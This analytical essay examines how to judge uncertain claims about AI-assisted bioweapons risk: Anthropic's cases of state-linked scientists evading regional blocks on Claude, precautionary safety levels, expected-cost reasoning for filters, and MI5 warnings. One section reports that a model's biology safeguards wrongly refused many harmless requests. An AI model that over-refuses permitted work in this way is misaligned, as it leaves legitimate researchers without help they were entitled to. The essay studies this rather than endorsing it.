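Ordinary institutional secrecy is harder to tell apart from the secrecy of a weapons programme. A laboratory might keep its work quiet to protect a patent, to stay ahead of a rival, or because it does defensive research for an army. The researcher who asked for vague progress reports could have had any of these reasons. Anthropic could evidently tell what the molecules were, so the vagueness was probably meant to keep details from whoever would read the reports.

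It helps to ask who is being kept in the dark:

| Explanation | Who is kept in the dark | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons programme | Outsiders generally, and perhaps the programme's own scientists | Testimony from insiders, or work that only makes sense for a weapon |
| Ordinary science avoiding access limits | The AI company | Open publication of the same research |
| Commercial resale | The AI company, by the seller | Unrelated customers sharing one account |
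| Institutional secrecy | Rivals, the public or foreign governments | Similar secrecy about the institution's harmless projects |

Publication records could be especially useful for judging intent. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly inferred that they were working on a bomb. Their silence was informative because they had previously published freely. But publishing doesn't rule out a weapons programme, which could release some results as cover.

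Koblentz told Gounder that he would look at the researchers' publications and interests, the institution's affiliations, its funding, and any other evidence that the country has an active biological weapons programme. Anthropic describes institutions and funding in several cases, and in one it mentions international concerns about the country's work on similar toxins. It doesn't discuss any of the researchers' publication records. Koblentz accepts that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but thinks it would be a leap to treat these cases as evidence of one. Another expert, speaking anonymously, said the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers getting round regional blocks.

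### Thirty-five research efforts

Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 distinct research efforts, "most of them ordinary civilian science", and some with notable dual-use potential. These figures are the closest thing in the report to a base rate, which is how common a feature is in a whole group, before anyone considers the details of a particular case.

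It is only partial. Gounder points out that Anthropic didn't say how many of the 35 had dual-use potential. "Most" means at least 18, so the number could be from a few to 17, and possibly none of those had anything to do with weapons. The search also missed anyone who hid well enough, and Anthropic judged which projects were civilian from the same kind of records that are hard to interpret in the five cases.

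Even so, the search is useful for judging concealment. Suppose, for illustration, that one of the 35 efforts served a weapons programme, and that such a programme would be twice as likely as an ordinary laboratory to hide its use of Claude. Learning that a laboratory had hidden its use would then raise the probability that it served a weapons programme from one in 35 to about one in 18. If half of ordinary laboratories hide their use, a weapons programme can't be more than twice as likely to do so, because its probability of hiding can't exceed 100 percent. Everyone who uses Claude from a barred region has to get round the ban, so among those users evasion doesn't by itself distinguish a weapons programme from an ordinary laboratory.

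Other details could still shift the estimate. Ordinary scientists presumably use resellers more often than they plan to make a virus more harmful at a military institute, so such a plan should count for more. But armies also study infections that threaten their own troops, so nobody can say how much more without knowing how many military institutes do such work for defense.

An analyst following Directive 203 might write that scientists linked to state institutions almost certainly (95 to 99 percent) used Claude for dual-use research. Confidence would be high for an analyst who had seen Anthropic's records and moderate for an outsider relying on the company's word. The analyst might also judge it very unlikely (5 to 20 percent) that a typical project among the five served a weapons programme. Confidence here would be low, because the judgement depends mostly on a guess about how many state-linked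 laboratories do such work.

### The Soviet comparison

Anthropic points out that researchers may not know what their own work is for. Its example is Biopreparat, the nominally civilian part of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Most of Biopreparat's thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, described scientists who learned the real purpose only after they were promoted to an inner circle.

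The example shows that innocent-looking work by sincere people can contribute to a weapon, and that "intent" can mean the scientist's or the sponsor's. When Anthropic says it doesn't assert that the scientists intended harm, it leaves open what their governments intended. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, expressed a broader doubt in Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised".

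But the example can't show how often this happens. Alibek's account suggests that a scientist inside a secret weapons programme will probably believe the work is innocent. A reader of the Anthropic report instead needs to know how likely it is that a scientist who believes this is inside such a programme. Suppose a country has a million scientists who think their work is innocent, and 10,000 of them are wrong. Most scientists in the weapons programme might then be misled, but 99 percent of the scientists who think their work is innocent would be right.

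Anthropic writes that open malice often indicates an unsophisticated user, because sophisticated users can hide their aims behind plausible research. But if stated malice is evidence of a threat, and its absence is what a sophisticated user with harmful aims would show, then nothing a scientist writes to Claude could count in the scientist's favour. Analysts made the same mistake about Iraq when they treated failed searches for weapons as proof that the weapons were well hidden.

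Innocent-looking work should lower the probability of a weapons programme at least a little, because some programmes give themselves away and ordinary science rarely looks like weapons work. The reduction may be small if the programme is skilled at hiding. Anthropic doesn't claim that innocent-looking work is irrelevant, and it classed most of the 35 efforts as civilian. But it doesn't explain why those efforts looked harmless when similar evidence left the five cases under suspicion.

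A company reading the messages of Biopreparat's junior scientists might have learned a good deal about their experiments and nothing about the purpose.

### How the cases reached the public

Many news reports kept the main qualifications. CBS News described weapons development as "possible" in its headline. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quoted the sentence about imminence and explained why intent is hard to determine. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* said the company wasn't alleging intent to cause harm, although its headline also mentioned separate cases linked to Iran.

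Other headlines added the missing intent. Leong's *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (2026) described research that could support weapons as attempts to build them. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* did much the same, and Fox News' *Bioweapon threat exposed as Anthropic sounds alarm on foreign actors* (2026) described those actors as "plotting virus experiments". Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* went furthest, saying in its opening sentence that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons", which the company never claimed.

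Careful writers made mistakes too. McPhillips, writing for CNN, made a reassuring finding look alarming by reporting that Anthropic had found about 35 research efforts "with potentially concerning activity", when the company had called most of them ordinary. McPhillips also quoted Anthropic's remark that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, but that remark comes from the section on hacking, and the people in the biology cases were trained scientists. Gounder, whose commentary is mostly careful, says one grant applicant wanted to make viruses better at evading the immune system, but Anthropic says the application explicitly focused on weakening them.

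Anthropic's presentation made such readings more likely by putting the cases under the heading of biological misuse, in a report that also covers spyware, fraud and missiles. The Associated Press used the phrase "bad actors" in ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) when summarising the whole report, where most of the people fit that description.

The strongest claim came from Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense responsible for biological defence programmes, who reviewed the report before its release. He told Volz that the findings were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. He also said that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons.

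If Weber is right about those countries, a weapons programme becomes a more plausible explanation for any secretive laboratory there. But even a government with such a programme pays for a lot of other biology, so state funding doesn't show that a scientist is developing weapons. Weber may have known more about these cases than Anthropic published, but the remarks Volz quotes include no further evidence about the five projects.

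*AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* (Combs, 2026) quotes a social media user who complained that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified". That is largely true for the public, because nobody can look up a scientist whose name and country are secret. Anthropic could get a better check while keeping those details private. Under a confidentiality agreement, it could show the files to several specialists, including someone as sceptical as Koblentz, and ask each separately how likely it is that each project served a weapons programme. It could then publish their answers and the reasons for any disagreement without identifying anyone.

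## Acting before the evidence is in

A decision rule specifies what to do given an estimate of how probable something is. Someone could sensibly accept both the estimate "this model probably can't help a novice make a weapon" and the rule "apply strong safeguards unless we can rule out such help", just as people carry umbrellas when rain is unlikely.

Intelligence services try to keep estimates separate from policy decisions. Analysts estimate the chance of an attack, and political leaders decide whether to evacuate a city, because that decision also depends on the downsides of evacuating. Several decisions may rely on the same estimate. A 10 percent chance might justify extra guards but not an evacuation, so an analyst who calls it "likely" because she wants the guards misleads whoever is considering the evacuation. Leaders who suspect that analysts are arguing for a policy may also stop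 believing their estimates.

### How "cannot rule out" became a reason to act

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of stronger protections against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company had to apply these protections to any model that reached a capability threshold, and to any model it had not yet shown to be far enough below one. After trials such as the one in which people with Opus 4 wrote better plans, Anthropic could no longer show that the model was far enough below the threshold. It said it had "not yet determined" whether the model actually needed the protections.

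The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants weaker safeguards. That is a reasonable way to run a company, but readers learn very little about the model from the phrase "cannot rule out." Someone could use it whether they think the chance of dangerous uplift is 3 percent or 60 percent. Whether a company can rule out uplift also depends on how thoroughly it has tested, since a company that has run no tests can't rule out anything.

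OpenAI took a similar step on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which carries out multi-step tasks for users. The *ChatGPT agent system card* says OpenAI "decided to treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry. OpenAI defined High as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this. The *GPT-5* system card repeats the precaution in almost the same words.

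A company that has "no definitive evidence" that a model has crossed a threshold might still think it 80 percent likely that it has. Fortune (2025) quoted a social media thread in which Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, wrote that the company couldn't say for sure that its model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". That judgment about the release could be right even if the model turned out to be harmless.

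Precise wording is hard to maintain. *GPT Agent Is Standing By* quotes Barak calling the agent the first model that OpenAI had "classified" as High, which sounds more like a finding than "decided to treat" does. A reader discussing *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was unsure how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached the level from one it was treating as if it had.

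### From precaution to finding

Some journalists reported the precautions accurately. NBC DFW told readers that Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the benchmark. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* has an alarming headline but quotes OpenAI's caveat in full.

Anthropic's decision mostly showed how the company handles uncertainty, since a less cautious company might have released Opus 4 with ordinary safeguards. But others treated the decision as evidence about the model. Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025) said that it "underscores just how powerful and potentially dangerous" AI systems had become.

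The headline of Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) leaves out the "might" in the article's first sentence. Semafor also reported that OpenAI was treating the model as High because it could potentially "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". It took that quotation from a sentence in which OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this.

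IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk, Strengthens Safety Measures* (2025) changed the meaning of OpenAI's caveat. OpenAI had said it lacked definitive evidence of what the model could do. IBTimes UK reported that there was no direct evidence that the model had already enabled severe harm, and added that testing "revealed" it could assist non-experts in harmful actions. A reader would conclude that OpenAI had established the ability and lacked only evidence that it had led to severe harm.

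Such reports could discourage precaution. If journalists treat every precaution as an admission of danger, a company has a reason to wait until it is sure, or to strengthen its safeguards without announcing it. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, gave OpenAI the opposite incentive by praising it for acting without definitive evidence.

### The arithmetic of precaution

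The simplest rule for acting under uncertainty is to act when the probability of harm times the cost of that harm exceeds the cost of acting. The figures below are invented. They put a price on deaths, which many people dislike, but any decision about safeguards does this implicitly.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a new model gives dangerous uplift. If it does, a year of unrestricted release would cause an average of $400 million of harm, after accounting for how rare attacks are. Otherwise, release would cause none. The expected harm is $80 million (0.20 × $400 million). The company can apply basic filters or strict ones.

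| Option | Cost of acting | Share of harm prevented | Expected harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filters | $0 | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| Basic filters | $20 million | 50% | $40 million | $20 million |
| Strict filters | $70 million | 90% | $72 million | $2 million |

The company should install basic filters even though the model is probably harmless. The filters are worth having whenever the chance of dangerous uplift is above 10 percent, so colleagues who estimate it at 15 and 30 percent don't need to settle their disagreement first.

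The strict filters also prevent slightly more harm than they cost, but the basic filters are the better choice here because the strict ones cost $50 million more and prevent only $32 million more harm. A company can easily miss this if it asks only whether to act and doesn't compare the two options. The strict filters would become the better choice if the chance of dangerous uplift were above about 31 percent.

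### Can a large enough loss justify anything?

This arithmetic can support any precaution if the imagined catastrophe is big enough. For a loss of $1,000 trillion, even a one-in-a-million chance gives an expected loss of $1 billion, which would justify the strict filters many times over, and perhaps a ban on the model. Nobody can tell a chance of one in a million from one in a billion, so the answer depends almost entirely on a made-up number.

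Governments have reasoned similarly. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney argued in November 2001 that if there was a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as though it were certain. The expected-cost rule doesn't support this, because for the same possible loss, a 1 percent chance justifies only a hundredth of the expense that certainty would.

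A better calculation includes the harms of acting, some of which could also be enormous. A filter that blocks a bioterrorist may also block a virologist whose work would have stopped a pandemic. If a tiny chance of catastrophe counts in favour of the filter, the tiny chance that it blocks work that would have prevented one must count against it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has similarly criticised strong versions of the precautionary principle, arguing that every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a rule against taking risks forbids them all.

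Preferring steps that can be undone also helps. Anthropic described its decision on Opus 4 as "precautionary and provisional". A company can loosen a filter within weeks, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. When the evidence is poor, that difference is a reason to accept a filter that may prove unnecessary, and to ask for much better evidence before an irreversible release.

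The company can also pay for more information before it decides. In the invented example, a perfect test would let it use strict filters if the model was dangerous and none if it wasn't. This would raise the expected net benefit from $20 million to $58 million, so the test would be worth up to $38 million. Real tests are imperfect and therefore worth less, but the Active Site laboratory trial cost only $1.9 million. A test that could not move the estimate below 10 percent or above 31 percent would be worth nothing for this decision, because the company would choose basic filters whatever the result.

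These replies make it harder to win an argument just by imagining a larger disaster, but none of them produces a reliable probability for a very rare catastrophe. Anthropic places the danger from AI and biology "firmly in the category of low-probability/high-impact scenarios", where estimates of expected harm are most sensitive to guesses.

### The price of blocking too much

Anthropic's experience with Claude Fable 5 provides some evidence of how precautions can burden users. When it released the model, the company blocked almost all questions about biology and accepted that many of the blocks would be mistakes. *"Access versus catastrophe"* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users complained of harmless requests setting off the safeguards and of sessions stopping in the middle of a task.

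False alarms are hard to avoid when so few of the people asking questions are dangerous. Suppose that ten of every million biology questions come from someone who wants a weapon, and that a filter catches nine of them while wrongly blocking 1 percent of the rest. It will block about 10,000 innocent questions, more than 1,000 for every dangerous one it catches.

In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules that separate allowed questions from restricted ones. It said this cut biology "fallbacks" by about 85 percent across its products. In a fallback, an older and less capable model, Opus 5, answers instead of Fable 5. Fable 5 now helps far more often with laboratory results, symptoms and ordinary study, but dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology is still restricted.

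If the questions that now get through are all harmless, about 85 percent of the earlier fallbacks were unnecessary. That is a large error rate, but it doesn't measure how much harm the errors did. Many users presumably got an adequate answer from Opus 5, while others may have given up or gone to a competitor. The remaining burden also falls on a small group of people, such as virologists, who may still trigger the filter every day.

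According to Constantin, Anthropic said at the time of the cut that its tests had found "significant uplift" for a would-be weapon maker, so the cut doesn't mean the company had changed its mind about the danger. Loosening the rule would still make sense if Anthropic had found a less restrictive way to block the same dangerous questions. It would also make sense if the company was losing customers. To tell which explanation is right, an outsider would need to know how many harmful requests the filter missed and how many harmless ones it blocked, both before and after the change.

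### The MI5 warning

An estimate needs to be accurate and clear, but a warning must also reach someone in time to act and persuade them to do so. A successful warning may later look like a mistake because the attack never happens.

On 13 October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, gave his annual speech on threats to the country. Al-Monitor's *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) reports that his greatest concern about the misuse of AI was terrorists developing biological weapons, or even creating new pathogens. Egypt Independent's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) adds that he said this potential had not yet been realised. His remarks on AI and terrorism included several different kinds of claim:

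| What McCallum said | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| MI5 has caught potential attackers using AI to improve reconnaissance and attack methods | Something MI5 has observed |
| AI is already "supercharging" some threats, especially in cybersecurity | A judgement about the present |
| A terrorist attack is "highly likely" | An estimate, though not about AI |
| AI could help people make destructive biological weapons | A possibility, with no probability |
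| Less sophisticated attackers "may have a capability uplift" if governments don't set effective guardrails | A possibility that depends on policy |

So McCallum did not say that terrorists were using AI to make biological weapons, or that they probably would. "Greatest concern" isn't an estimate of probability either. Under the expected-cost rule, people can reasonably worry most about something unlikely if it would be terrible enough.

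His point about guardrails also combines an assessment with a case for regulation. A security chief is entitled to recommend precautions, but listeners should judge the recommendation separately from the assessment. They might accept that uplift is possible and still think a particular regulation would be too burdensome.

EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) handled the speech well by including the UK AI Security Institute's caution that results from controlled tests may not carry over to real work. It also reported that MI5 has set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which draws on the institute's expertise. Farah Pandith, an expert on extremism, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026) that the centre makes sense. Her example of what AI already does for extremists,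 a computer-generated newsreader in an Islamic State propaganda video, is good evidence about propaganda but almost no evidence about biology.

### When warnings wear out

In the spring of 1973, Israel put its forces on alert because its leaders feared an Egyptian attack. The head of military intelligence had thought war unlikely, and he seemed to be right when no attack came. He gave the same advice that autumn, and Israel delayed full mobilisation until the day Egypt and Syria attacked. The spring alert had been expensive, and it made signs of the autumn attack easier to dismiss.

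Annual speeches face a milder version of this problem. According to the introduction to *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (McCallum, 2025), the country faced the biggest shifts in MI5's mission since the September 11 attacks. In 2026, McCallum spoke of "a new era of national security". Both may be true, but an audience that hears every autumn that things have never been so serious will eventually stop listening.

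Losing confidence in a warning after a few quiet years is often bad reasoning, though. Suppose a listener thinks the annual chance of an AI-assisted biological attack is equally likely to be 5 percent or 1 percent. Ten years without an attack would happen about 60 percent of the time at the higher rate and 90 percent of the time at the lower, so after ten such years the listener should be only about 60 percent sure of the lower rate. A forecast with a date, like the 2008 commission's, at least lets people find out if it was wrong.

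Warnings stay credible longer when officials can lower them as well as raise them. Britain publishes a terrorism threat level on a fixed scale, and officials lowered it from "severe" to "substantial" in February 2022. By May 2026 it was back at "severe", which means an attack is "highly likely", according to ProtectUK's *Terrorism threat levels* (2026). The scale has a flaw, since only the top level, "critical", gives any indication of when an attack might come. But people who have seen officials lower the level have some reason to pay attention when they raise it.

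McCallum also made his warnings more credible by stating their limits. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that when he raised the danger of AI systems acting without human control, he said he was not predicting science-fiction doom scenarios. A year later he said the biological threat had not materialised. If he drops that qualification in a future speech, listeners will know that something has changed.

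### Pressure to alarm and pressure to reassure

Some people distrust such warnings whatever they contain. *Spook season with McCallum* (2024), published in the left-wing newspaper Morning Star, told readers to be "doubly suspicious" of political speeches by security officials and accused Britain's services of having publicised bogus evidence. *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat* (Adler, 2026) compared the 2026 speech to the script of a spy film. Suspicion is fair, because agencies are blamed more for missing an attack than for raising an unnecessary alarm, and alarm can help them win money. But a motive to exaggerate doesn't make a warning false, whether it comes from an agency or an AI company.

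Politicisation means shaping analysis to support a policy already chosen. In a well-documented dispute in 2002, Christian Westermann, an analyst at the US State Department, objected to language that a senior official, John Bolton, wanted to use about a Cuban biological weapons programme. Witnesses told the Senate in 2005 that Bolton had berated Westermann and tried to have him moved to other work. Bolton replied that he had lost trust in Westermann because of his conduct, not his views. Westermann kept his job, and by 2004 the intelligence agencies had become less sure that Cuba had such a programme.

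Pressure can also push analysts to reassure. In 1967 American commanders in Vietnam wanted the official count of enemy forces to stay below 300,000, partly because a higher figure would have contradicted their claims of progress. CIA analysts who counted part-time fighters thought the total was far larger. The agency's leaders accepted the commanders' approach in November, less than three months before the Tet Offensive.

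When AI companies tie expensive safeguards to a phrase like "cannot rule out", the specialist who chooses the wording in effect decides whether the safeguards apply. Colleagues who want an early release will push for "ruled out", and colleagues who fear a disaster will push for "cannot rule out". Neither group has to mention costs, because the argument appears to be about biology.

A company could reduce this pressure by collecting its specialists' probabilities before anyone discusses the release, and then publishing the estimate and the rule separately. For example, it might write that it puts the chance that a model meets the threshold at between 5 and 30 percent, and that it is applying strong safeguards because they would be worth their cost at anything above 2 percent. A journalist would find it hard to report that as proof of danger. An executive who disliked the safeguards would have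 to dispute the 2 percent figure, which is a judgement about costs that executives are supposed to make, instead of the biologists' estimate.
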